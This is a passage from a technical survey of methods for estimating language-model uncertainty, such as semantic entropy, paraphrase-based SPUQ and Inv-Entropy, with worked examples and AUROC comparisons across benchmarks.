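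A score that takes less computation did slightly better, with an average of 0.790. Pandey and colleagues counted words of doubt, such as "maybe", in the model's written reasoning and divided by one more than the number of checking phrases, such as "let me verify". They then combined this ratio with the model's stated confidence. Responses with no words of doubt made up a quarter of the total and were right 96% of the time. The score needs only one response, while semantic entropy needs ten, each with thousands of tokens of reasoning.

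In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured agreement more simply, as the share of samples that give the most common answer, so a seven-to-three split scores 0.7. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple choice. With eight samples, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.794 in maths, 0.755 in science and technology, and 0.713 in the humanities. The model's stated confidence, averaged over the same number of samples, scored slightly higher in all three areas.

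Averaging agreement and stated confidence worked better than using either alone. With two samples, the combination scored 0.842, 0.802 and 0.749, higher than either measure alone scored with eight. In a comparison on one of the models, agreement was a weaker signal when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. This may be because a model that reasons at length considers and rejects alternatives that would otherwise have appeared as different answers in separate samples.

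### Varied responses that are all acceptable

Semantic entropy can also be high when all of a model's answers are correct. A model that is asked for a prime number below ten and answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often has a semantic entropy of 2 bits, more than twice that of the model that sometimes answers Canberra and sometimes Sydney. AmbigQA contains less obvious cases. One of its questions asks about the size of a criminal jury, which depends on the jurisdiction, so 6, 12 and some other numbers all count as correct.

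*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) compares three imaginary models on the question "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. The first model gives a different sensible answer each time. The second also gives a different answer each time, but some of its answers are nonsense. Both have the highest possible semantic entropy. The third mostly repeats the same nonsense answer, so its semantic entropy is low.

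They propose measuring the probability of an adequate response instead, which they call PROBAR. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each sampled response is a reasonable answer to the question, and the score is the share that pass:

PROBAR = (number of adequate responses) / (number of responses)

PROBAR is 1 when all ten responses are sensible but different. It can also detect persistent errors, since it is 0 when all ten responses repeat the same error and the judge recognises it.

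Ilia and Aziz compared the measures on OPT, a family of older open models, using ten samples per prompt. PROBAR generally separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions about a passage. On 50 ambiguous questions, PROBAR still did better when people grouped the responses for semantic entropy by hand, so bad grouping cannot explain the difference. On AmbigQA, PROBAR did better for three of the four model sizes.

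Part of PROBAR's advantage may come from the judge. For the questions about a passage, Ilia and Aziz used Mistral-Nemo, a newer model than OPT, as the judge and gave it the passage. A capable judge given the source text can catch many errors without any measure of uncertainty. On AmbigQA, the judge had no passage and relied on what it had learned in training. A judge that had also wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would accept all ten wrong answers.

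## Measuring uncertainty by rewording the prompt

Repeated sampling keeps the wording of a question fixed, so it cannot show how the model would have answered a paraphrase. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" Jay-Z is about 17 years older, but GPT-3 answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%, so further samples would mostly have repeated the mistake. When they tried four paraphrases, two got "Yes" and two got "No", each with a likelihood of at least 83%.

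A model that understands a question should give the same answer to every paraphrase of it, because the right answer does not depend on the wording. If a model gives conflicting answers to two paraphrases of a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong. Agreement across all the paraphrases, however, does not show whether the answer is right.

### What variation can and cannot reveal

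Song and colleagues make this idea precise for a much simpler kind of model, one that takes in numbers and returns a single number. Let f be the true function and g the model's version of it. Nobody can observe f directly, but suppose we know which changes to the input leave f the same, just as a paraphrase leaves the right answer the same. Their Lemma 2.1 concerns small random changes of this kind, with variance σ²:

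variance of g / σ² ≈ |∇g|² × sin²θ

Here ∇g is the gradient of g, an arrow pointing in the direction in which g rises fastest. Its length, |∇g|, is the steepness of that rise, and θ is the angle between ∇g and ∇f. The two sides become equal as the changes shrink towards zero.

Suppose the input has two parts, a and b, which we can think of as a question's meaning and its wording, and the truth is f(a, b) = a. If the model computes a + 0.5b, its gradient is (1, 0.5), which has a squared length of 1.25, and sin²θ is 0.2. Multiplying these gives 0.25. A direct check gives the same result, because any change in b moves the output by half as much, so the variance b adds to the output is a quarter of b's own variance.

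| Model computes | Variance when only b changes | Error at a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| a + 0.5b | 0.25σ² | 0 |
| a + 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3a | 0 | 2 |
| 10a + 5b | 25σ² | 9 |

The model that computes a + 10 is always wrong by 10, but its output does not depend on b, so rewording cannot expose the error. A persistent error in a language model is the same kind of mistake. In the second row, the model happens to be right at b = 0 but would be wrong for other values of b. An uncertainty score based on rewording would flag this correct answer as uncertain.

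The lemma therefore shows that a model with high variance responds to something it should ignore, but the error can be any size when the variance is low. High variances are also hard to compare, because they depend on steepness as well as on the angle. For example, the function 10a + 5b has the same angle as a + 0.5b but 100 times the variance.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is too simple to describe a real language model. A paraphrase is not a tiny step in a space of numbers, and rewording a sentence always changes its meaning at least slightly. If every change to b also shifted a by a tenth as much, even a perfect model would have a variance of 0.01σ².

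### Variation within and between wordings

Suppose someone samples equally many responses to each of several wordings of a question and pools them. The entropy of the pool splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within each wording + mutual information between wording and answer

The second part is how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero if every wording leads to the same answer probabilities. In the table, a model answers two wordings of a question about a date, and its only possible answers are "1912" and "1913".

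| Chance of "1912", first wording | Chance of "1912", second wording | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| 55% | 45% | 1 bit | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first row, using only one of the wordings would give an entropy of 0.47 bits, less than half of the total. It would give the same 0.47 bits in the last row, where the second wording adds nothing.

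*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) proposes a measure that takes less compute because it needs only one response per wording. The measure is the share of paraphrases that get the most common answer when the temperature is zero. Without random sampling, responses to the same wording don't vary, and the paper describes the remaining variation between wordings as "structural". But a temperature of zero turns a slight preference for one answer into a consistent choice, so the models in the third and fourth rows would get the same score.

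### Many wordings or many samples

A user who samples six responses to a question can use one wording for all of them or a different wording for each. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared these options on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On TriviaQA, their uncertainty measure had an AUROC of 0.790 with six GPT-3.5 responses to one wording and 0.849 with one response to each of six wordings. Even twelve responses to one wording gave only 0.835. On Natural Questions, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC less, from 0.668 to 0.696.

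The measure is the variance of the responses' embeddings, which is the average squared distance of the embedding vectors from their mean. Like entropy, it splits into a part within wordings and a part between them, but it does not require sorting the responses into groups. If "1912" is at position 0 on a line and "1913" is at position 1, the first row of the table above has a variance of 0.09 within wordings and 0.16 between them, for a total of 0.25.

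The AUROC of semantic entropy improved too, from 0.756 to 0.803 with six responses on TriviaQA, so the gain came mainly from the choice of prompts. Raising the temperature also improved the AUROC but, unlike paraphrasing, made the answers less accurate.

A standard result about averages explains why a new wording is worth more than another sample of an old one. Let B be the variance between wordings and W the variance within them. If someone samples s responses to each of n wordings, the estimate of the average response has a variance of

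B / n + W / (n × s)

With a fixed budget, n × s is constant, so the second term stays the same and adding wordings can only shrink the first. In theory, one response per wording is therefore always best. In the experiments, most of the gain came from the first few extra wordings. With twelve responses on TriviaQA, four wordings scored 0.874 and six scored 0.864, a difference within the variation between runs.

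#### Base and chat models

Cox and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, with a chat version trained on human preferences. All the models in the table are now old, and none generates long reasoning before answering.

| Model | Questions | Twelve responses to one wording | Two responses to each of six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
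| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2 Chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

The chat model gained 0.044 and 0.050, while the base model hardly gained. This is consistent with preference training making repeated responses to one wording more alike, as Liu's comparison of base and instruction-trained models suggested. If so, rewording would restore some of the lost variation, although the chat model still scored below the base model.

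Cox and colleagues offer a further explanation, that the chat model is more sensitive to wording. Their evidence is a sensitivity ratio, the variance between wordings divided by the total variance. Even if wording had no effect, this ratio would be above zero, because the averages of small samples differ by chance. The average of s responses would have 1/s of the variance of a single response, so the ratio would be about 1/s. With two wordings and six responses to each, this baseline is about 16.7%. On TriviaQA, the ratio was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model.

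The formula weakens this evidence because it can give a model a higher ratio when its responses match more often, even if the model is no more sensitive to wording. When all the responses to a question match, both variances are zero and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. To avoid this, Cox and colleagues add 0.0001 to the top of the fraction and 0.0002 to the bottom, which makes the ratio 50% for such a question. Suppose the reported figures are averages over questions, half the questions have matching responses, and the other half have a ratio of 16.7% because wording makes no difference to them. The average is then (50% + 16.7%) / 2, or 33%, almost the same as the base model's 34.0%.

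With six wordings and two responses to each, the baseline is 50%, which removes this problem. The two models' ratios on TriviaQA were then 52.8% and 53.5%. Random variation has more influence in this set-up, which would also narrow the gap, but the evidence that preference training increased sensitivity to wording is weaker than the AUROC results.

### SPUQ and tests on newer models

Gao and colleagues developed SPUQ, short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", before Cox and colleagues' work. It rewords the prompt, adds meaningless tokens such as extra question marks, or changes the general instructions that come before it. It can also raise the temperature. One version of the confidence score is a weighted average of how similar the other answers are to the original answer:

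confidence = Σ wᵢ × similarity(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the similarity between the i-th reworded prompt and the original, so a less similar paraphrase counts for less. Suppose three paraphrases with weights of 0.9 get the original answer and one with a weight of 0.3 gets an unrelated answer. The confidence is 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.9, compared with 0.75 without weights. In the Jay-Z example, half the paraphrases got the original answer, and the confidence was 0.50.

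SPUQ reduced expected calibration error by 50% on average in tests on five models from OpenAI and Google. Researchers calculate this error by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. If the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.9 and 60% of them are right, the gap is 0.3. Calibration error does not measure whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. If every answer got a score of 0.5 and half were right, the calibration error would be zero, but the AUROC would be only 0.5.

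The 50% cannot be attributed to rewording alone. Gao and colleagues chose the type of rewording, the temperature and the similarity measure for each model and set of questions, using 30 examples with known answers. They often chose a higher temperature, which by itself makes answers agree less and so lowers an overconfident score. Among the ways of changing the prompt, paraphrasing gave the lowest error in more than half of the comparisons. The benefit levelled off at about five changed prompts.

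*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested SPUQ with four rewordings on newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang describe SPUQ's AUROC as "competitive but not leading". Several methods that sampled a single wording five times and compared the answers by entailment did better. This comparison does not isolate the effect of rewording, because SPUQ also compared answers differently, by embedding similarity. Measures based on embeddings generally did worse in the study, probably because two answers with different dates or names can have similar embeddings. A method that combined rewording with an entailment test might have scored higher.

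### The same formula with different labels

Cox and colleagues call the variation between wordings epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model does not know. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the same entropy formula but call the variation between prompts aleatoric, because their prompts are clarifications instead of paraphrases.

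Their example is "Who is the president of this country?" A clarification might add that "this country" refers to the US. Suppose there are three possible countries, and the model knows the president of each. Given one clarified prompt for each country, the model gives three different answers, each with certainty. The total entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, all of it between prompts. Now suppose the prompts are three paraphrases of the original question, such as "Who is this country's president?", and the model picks evenly among the three presidents every time. The total is again 1.58 bits, but all of it is within prompts.

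Each label suits its own set of prompts. No amount of training could teach a model which country the user means, so Hou and colleagues attribute disagreement between the answers to different clarifications to ambiguity in the question. Paraphrases have the same right answer, so a better model would answer them consistently. Cox and colleagues therefore attribute disagreement between those answers to a fault in the model.

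The formula is older than both. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers first used it with several versions of a model instead of several prompts.

| What varies | Meaning of the part between | Label for the part between | Label for the part within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Different models disagree | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Clarifications (Hou and colleagues) | The answer depends on what the user meant | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
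| Paraphrases (Cox and colleagues) | The answer depends on how the user said it | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

The labels for the part within prompts are less reliable. If a model's guesses at the medieval bishop's birth year vary equally under every wording, Cox and colleagues' scheme would label the variation aleatoric, although it comes from missing knowledge. If a model gives different answers when asked for a prime number below ten, Hou and colleagues' scheme would label the variation epistemic, although the model has all the knowledge it needs. Hou and colleagues assume that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they concede that their reading of the part within prompts departs from the usual definition.

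A third view is that a vague prompt causes *epistemic* uncertainty. In "Prompting the Unknown", Zhang and colleagues argue that the uncertainty is epistemic because adding information to the prompt reduces it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) applies similar reasoning to prompt templates, since a developer can replace a confusing template with a clearer one. The views differ partly on who has to be able to reduce the uncertainty. More training would not reveal which country the user means, but the user could name it. The terms "between paraphrases" and "between clarifications" are less ambiguous than either label because they describe what the experimenter varied.

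#### How well clarifications detect ambiguity

Hou and colleagues tested their measure on 200 questions from AmbigQA, some of them ambiguous. They used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions and GPT-4 to write the clarifications. Using the entropy between clarifications to identify the ambiguous questions gave an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. With the dataset's own clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so much of the remaining error came from clarifications that GPT-4 missed or got wrong.

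Hou and colleagues also tested how well their method detects wrong answers. For this task, a model paraphrased questions from Natural Questions and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though the paper calls these paraphrases clarifications. The total entropy over these prompts had an AUROC of 0.723 on Natural Questions and 0.897 on GSM8K, against 0.638 and 0.882 for semantic entropy. These results, like Cox and colleagues', support using rewording to detect errors, but they don't show that the part of the entropy due to differences between prompts measures ambiguity.

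One GSM8K problem shows how a paraphrase can become a clarification. John spends 6 hours boating and 3 hours swimming on vacation, then watches three shows of 2 hours each. The problem continues, "This was 30% of the time he spent", and the solver must work out how long John spent sightseeing if that took 40% of the time. If "this" means only the shows, the vacation lasted 20 hours and the answer is 8. If it means everything so far, the vacation lasted 50 hours and the answer is 20. Hou and colleagues asked for paraphrases that were easier to understand and solve, which encourages the paraphrasing model to choose one reading. If it chooses different readings in different paraphrases, the answers will differ even if the model that solves the problem makes no mistake.

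### Isolating one source at a time

Several papers from 2026 try to separate the sources of uncertainty by experiment. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* describes changing one thing at a time and calculating semantic entropy over the five responses that result:

- For the prompt, the researchers used five paraphrases, with one model at a temperature of zero.
- For the model's knowledge, they kept the prompt fixed and trained five slightly different versions of the model.
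- For random sampling, they kept both the prompt and the model fixed and sampled five responses.

The table gives the AUROC of each score for detecting wrong answers.

| Model | Questions | Paraphrases | Versions of the model | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3 27B | TriviaQA | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
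| Gemma 3 27B | GSM8K | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On TriviaQA, paraphrasing did clearly better than repeated sampling for the larger model and slightly worse for the smaller one. The model was wrong 17% of the time when both scores were low and 83% of the time when both were high. On GSM8K, none of the scores was much use, and wrong answers from Gemma 3 27B tended to vary less than right ones. The paper describes two rules for marking answers, one based on shared words and one on entailment. The two could disagree about long worked solutions, so the GSM8K figures deserve less weight.

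The score meant to measure gaps in knowledge did no better than guessing on TriviaQA. This is probably because the five versions were too alike. They all started from the same model, and each had only one light round of extra training on the same data. A fact missing from the original model would probably be missing from all five, and they might all give the same wrong answer.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* calls the variation between paraphrases "input ambiguity", but the name doesn't fit its own example. The question asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. This is clear, yet it got an ambiguity score of 0.72, which is about the entropy in bits of four matching answers and one different answer. The paper recommends asking the user to clarify the question when this score is high, but that would not help here.

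To isolate the effect of missing information, Zhang and colleagues deleted a growing share of the background text from 100 multiple-choice medical questions and sampled 100 responses each time. The more they deleted, the less accurate and more varied the answers became. The design also controls for two other sources of variation, since each question has one right answer and choosing an option leaves no room for different phrasing. But deleting words at random can garble the text, which a model may handle badly for reasons other than missing information. Deleting whole sentences or specific facts is a cleaner test, and it gave the same overall result.

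Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, break down Hou and colleagues' measure further by attributing a share of the entropy between clarifications to each phrase that causes it. In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. If all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "Yes" only for a customer at a financial institution, the chance of "Yes" is 25% and the entropy is 0.81 bits.

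If someone clarifies only who the man is, the average entropy falls by 0.31 bits to 0.5. If the bank is already clear, clarifying the man removes the remaining 0.5 bits. The reduction from a clarification therefore depends on what is already clear. The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff fairly, averages each phrase's reduction over every order in which one could clarify the phrases. Each phrase gets (0.31 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.41 bits, and the two shares add up to the total of 0.81, apart from rounding. Counting only the last clarification would give each phrase 0.5 bits, for a total of 1 bit, which is more than the original 0.81.

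Unlike the three scores in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, the Shapley shares add up to a total in this way, but that total covers only the uncertainty that comes from ambiguity. The method also chooses the readings of each phrase independently, so it includes a bank robber at a riverbank, which Lee and colleagues themselves consider implausible.

### The cost of rewording

Paraphrasing takes little more time or computation than repeated sampling. One request to a language model can produce all the paraphrases, and the model under test can answer them in parallel. If five wordings are enough, as Gao and colleagues' results suggest, the method needs one request for paraphrases plus five or six answers. That is still a lot of computation for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer.

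Working through combinations of clarifications takes far more computation. With four ambiguous phrases, three readings of each and five answers per combination, the Shapley method would need 3⁴ × 5 = 405 answers to a single question.

### Paraphrases that change the meaning

A paraphrase that changes the question can make a reliable model look uncertain. If a model answers five wordings correctly but one asks something else and has a different answer, the answers split four to one, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Two of the Jay-Z paraphrases began "Is it likely that" and "Is it possible that", which changed the question slightly, though the answer to both should still have been yes. SPUQ's weights reduce the influence of paraphrases that look very different from the original, but they do little about a small edit that changes the meaning, such as a wrong date.

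A paraphrase can also hide uncertainty. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) tests ways of detecting ambiguous questions by rewriting them with fixed rules that ignore meaning. When the researchers had a language model write free paraphrases instead, the AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.637, and the measured uncertainty was lower than with no rewriting. This is probably because a capable paraphraser has to interpret the question, and may settle on one reading without indicating the others. In the vacation problem, all the paraphrases might make it clear that "this" means the shows, and the answers would then agree.

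Some kinds of rewording change a model's probabilities more than others, even when the information stays the same. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports tests on 24 scenarios in which a model weighed evidence. Ordinary paraphrases kept the model's probabilities within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases, but moving the evidence to the front of the prompt did so in only 70.8% to 81.3%. An experimenter who tried only paraphrases would therefore miss the model's sensitivity to where the evidence appears.

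The result also depends on how actively the paraphraser searches for wordings that make the model fail. Mild paraphrases may miss a weakness, whereas a generator trained to find failures, such as the one Yu and colleagues built, will make a model look less stable than it is for ordinary users. They note that the range of paraphrases their generator produces is hard to characterise, so its score is difficult to interpret as the chance that a typical user will get a different answer.

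This matters most when someone needs a guarantee. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It uses questions with known answers to set the threshold for including an answer, and the guarantee holds if new questions are statistically like those. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that a model's confidence can change considerably between paraphrases even with this method. To address this, they train a small model to predict the answer from the language model's internal states, and combine its predictions over several paraphrases before setting the threshold. If users reword only the new questions, the guarantee also requires the paraphrasing process to bring the scores for those questions into line with the scores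 used to set the threshold.

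## Estimating which prompts could have produced a response

Methods such as SPUQ reword a prompt and measure how much the responses differ. Inv-Entropy also uses reworded prompts and their responses, but it computes how likely each version of the prompt is to have produced each response. Song and colleagues describe the resulting score as the diversity of prompts that could have led to a given output.

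They give two reasons for working backwards from responses to prompts. The experiments address the first, which is the asymmetry between the two. The second is that the method reweights reworded prompts that have drifted from the original meaning, and this can be checked with a calculation.

### The algorithm step by step

1. **Reword the prompt.** In the main experiments, ChatGPT wrote nine paraphrases of each question, which makes ten prompts with the original.
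2. **Collect responses.** The model under test answers each prompt five times, for a total of 50 responses.
3. **Draw a sample.** For each prompt, the software picks one of its five responses at random.
4. **Measure similarity.** It computes the similarity between every pair of prompts, and separately between every pair of sampled responses. This gives two tables of ten rows and ten columns.
5. **Normalize.** It divides each row by its sum, so that the row adds up to 1. The results are the matrices P_x for prompts and P_y for responses.
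6. **Multiply.** The product of the two matrices defines the probability of prompt i given response j:

   P(xᵢ | yⱼ) = (P_y P_x)[j, i] = Σₖ P_y[j, k] × P_x[k, i]

7. **Compute the score:**

   score = −Σᵢ P(xᵢ | yᵢ) log P(xᵢ | yᵢ)

8. **Repeat.** It goes through steps 3 to 7 thirty times and averages the scores.

The product in step 6 describes a two-step random walk. A walker starts at response j and moves to a response k, with higher probability the more similar k is to j. It then crosses to the prompt that produced k and moves from there to a similar prompt i.

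Suppose three paraphrases ask for the capital of Australia, and a model answers "Canberra", "Canberra" and "Sydney". Each pair of prompts has a similarity of 0.9, and the two cities have a similarity of 0.5. The "Sydney" row of the response table is 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which becomes 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 after normalization. The rows for prompts contain 0.357 for the prompt itself and 0.321 for each of the others. The probability that the third prompt produced "Sydney" is then

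0.25 × 0.321 + 0.25 × 0.321 + 0.5 × 0.357 = 0.339

and the first and second prompts get 0.330 each. Only the third prompt produced "Sydney" in this sample, so Bayes' rule with equal weights would give it a probability of 1. Inv-Entropy gives almost equal probabilities because it works from similarities, which are all fairly high, instead of counting how often each prompt led to each response. The score is 1.0996, compared with 1.0986 if all three answers had been "Canberra". Such small differences do not affect the AUROC, which uses only the order of the scores.

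Resampling in step 8 needs no further responses from the model. It probably helps because a single draw uses only ten of the 50 responses already collected. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the AUROC was 0.604 with one draw, 0.762 with five and 0.777 with ten, and it hardly changed after that. Fewer responses per prompt can also be enough. In one comparison on TriviaQA, two responses per prompt gave an AUROC of 0.812 and six gave 0.820, so 20 responses in total did nearly as well as 60.

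### Generating prompts with GAAP

Song and colleagues also propose a method for rewording prompts, called GAAP (genetic algorithm-based adversarial perturbation). It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, recombines and alters a population of candidates, by analogy with evolution.

GAAP first picks out the key words of the question. It makes the initial population by changing one key word at a time, either deleting it or replacing it with a related word from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. The replacement can be a synonym, a broader term or a narrower one. Each generation then has three stages:

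- **Selection** picks parents at random, favouring those whose meaning is closer to the original question.
- **Crossover** cuts two parents at the same position and swaps their endings.
- **Mutation** replaces or deletes another word in each of the new sentences.

The next generation contains the parents, their offspring and the mutated offspring. The process stops after a set number of generations, or when every sentence in the population has a similarity to the original below 0.7. This threshold only determines when the process stops and does not remove individual sentences that fall below it. GAAP then draws its prompts from several generations, so that some are close to the original and others further away.

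The paper's example is a TriviaQA question about which golfer in 1982 became the fifth to win both the British and US Opens in the same year. Some of the ten altered versions are good paraphrases, such as one with "win" in place of "get". But four of the ten replace "golfer" with "driver", presumably because "driver" can mean a golfer who uses the club of that name. Two others use "medalist". Some versions also replace "championships" with "triple_crown" or "high_status", with the underscore left in.

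The answer to the original question is Tom Watson. A model asked about a "driver" may still give that answer, since the year and the two tournaments identify him. If it names a racing driver instead, it may be answering the question as worded. A changed answer is therefore much weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it would be with a faithful paraphrase.

GAAP nevertheless gave higher AUROCs than ChatGPT's paraphrases on three datasets with both of the models tested. A likely reason is that a model can recognise a question despite some damage to its wording only if it has learned the relevant fact well. If so, GAAP works by testing how well the model's knowledge withstands changes in wording, and the altered prompts do not need to keep the original meaning.

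### Only the diagonal counts

The formula in step 7 looks like an entropy but differs from the usual conditional entropy, which is

H(X|Y) = −Σⱼ P(yⱼ) Σᵢ P(xᵢ | yⱼ) log P(xᵢ | yⱼ)

The usual formula covers every pairing of a prompt with a response, but Song and colleagues include only the diagonal of the matrix, where each response is paired with the prompt that produced it. These ten probabilities come from ten different distributions, so they need not add up to 1. The formula appears in both the June 2025 version of the paper and Song's slides for a 2025 conference talk.

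A simplified case shows what difference this makes. Suppose there are ten prompts, every pair of prompts has the same similarity a, and every pair of responses has the same similarity b. Each diagonal entry is then

p = (1 + 9ab) / ((1 + 9a) × (1 + 9b))

and the score is −10 p log p. The table gives its value in nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms.

| Similarity of prompts | Identical responses (b = 1) | b = 0.5 | b = 0.19 | Wholly dissimilar responses (b = 0) |
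|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 0.99 | 2.303 | 2.304 | 2.306 | 2.314 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | 2.314 | 2.341 | 2.427 |
| 0 | 2.303 | 3.100 | 3.679 | 0 |

With a prompt similarity of 0.9, which is realistic for paraphrases, the score rises as the responses become less alike, as it should for detecting errors. But the ordinary entropy of each row falls, from 2.302585 for identical responses to 2.302581 at b = 0.5 and 2.302 at b = 0. Responses that differ more are easier to match to their prompts, so uncertainty about the prompt falls, as in the earlier example where "Lyon" could be traced to the paraphrase that produced it. The score therefore rises as uncertainty about the prompt falls, and it is useful as a warning because it leaves out the rest of the matrix.

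In the last row, where the prompts have nothing in common, the score rises from 2.303 to 3.679 as the responses diverge, and then falls to zero. This happens because −p log p increases until p reaches 1/e, or about 0.368, and then decreases. An ordinary entropy over ten prompts cannot exceed log 10, or 2.303, so half of the values in the table are too large to be ordinary entropies.

With ten equally similar prompts, p can pass the turning point of 0.368 only if their similarity is below about 0.19. A cosine similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1 should never be that low for paraphrases, but an entailment score could be if a rewording changed the meaning. When all the responses are identical, p is 0.1 with ten prompts but 0.5 with only two. Since 0.5 is already past the turning point, the score with two prompts would fall as soon as the responses began to differ.

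The top rows point to a more common problem. If all the prompts count as identical, the score is 2.303 whatever the responses are. At a prompt similarity of 0.99, ten completely dissimilar responses score 2.314, the same as moderately similar responses to looser paraphrases. The score therefore changes least with the responses when the paraphrases are nearly perfect, which is when conflicting answers are the strongest evidence of uncertainty. As a result, the ranking of questions depends partly on how varied the paraphrases happen to be, which has little to do with the model.

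### Drifted prompts get more influence

When all the diagonal entries are near 0.1, the score is close to a simple function of their sum, T:

score ≈ 2.303 + 1.303 × (T − 1)

In the random walk, T is the sum of the probabilities that a walk starting at a response ends at the prompt that produced it. These probabilities are higher when the prompts that differ in meaning are also the ones whose responses differ. A model that responds sensibly to changes in meaning can therefore score higher than one whose responses change when only the wording does.

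The four prompts from the section on entropy show this. Two are paraphrases asking for the capital of France, and two ask for the capital of Italy. Suppose prompts about the same country have a similarity of 0.9, prompts about different countries have 0.5, and "Paris" and "Rome" have 0.5. A model that answers "Paris", "Paris", "Rome", "Rome" gets a score of 1.421. A model that answers "Paris", "Rome", "Paris", "Rome", changing its answer with every paraphrase, gets 1.391 and so appears less uncertain. Song and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that similar prompts lead to different outputs, but here the model that behaves this way gets the lower score. The ordinary entropy of the rows ranks the two models correctly, with 1.381 for the consistent one and 1.386 for the other.

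This relates directly to the second reason for modelling prompts, which is that paraphrases that have drifted in meaning should be reweighted. Suppose nine of ten prompts have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the tenth has drifted, with a similarity of 0.6 to the rest. Suppose also that one response has a similarity of 0.5 to the other nine.

| Responses | Score | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are the same | 2.299 | – |
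| A faithful paraphrase gets the different response | 2.302 | 0.002 |
| The drifted prompt gets the different response | 2.316 | 0.016 |

The different response raises the score about seven times as much when it comes from the drifted prompt. In this case, reweighting increases the effect of prompts whose meaning has changed, which Song and colleagues wanted it to limit. SPUQ's weights do limit that effect here, because they give less weight to less similar paraphrases.

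These are small artificial cases, and real similarity tables are less regular. In the main experiments, all the prompts are ChatGPT paraphrases, which probably drift less than GAAP's. In those experiments, the score mostly measures how much the responses vary, and measures of variation are known to detect some errors.

### Results on five datasets

Song and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on five datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), Natural Questions, MMLU and GSM8K. They left out MMLU questions that cannot be paraphrased on their own, such as those that only ask which of the following statements is true. They always told the model to return only the name or the result.

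The table shows AUROCs for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The "forward" score is a variant that Song and colleagues built from the same matrices by using Bayes' rule to turn P(xᵢ|yᵢ) into P(yᵢ|xᵢ), with everything else unchanged. The best competing method was always DegMat or LUQ, which both measure how much repeated responses agree.

| Dataset | Inv-Entropy | Forward score | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
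| TriviaQA | 0.788 | 0.786 | 0.734 |
| SciQ | 0.740 | 0.681 | 0.726 |
| Natural Questions | 0.703 | 0.669 | 0.675 |
| MMLU | 0.780 | 0.710 | 0.648 |
| GSM8K | 0.695 | 0.650 | 0.678 |

Inv-Entropy came first on all five datasets, but its lead over the best competitor was large only on MMLU, and the reported margins of error are mostly between 0.04 and 0.06. It also differs from outside methods in several ways, such as its use of paraphrases, which semantic entropy lacks. The forward score uses the same paraphrases, responses and similarities as Inv-Entropy, so comparing the two is the fairest test of whether reasoning backwards helps.

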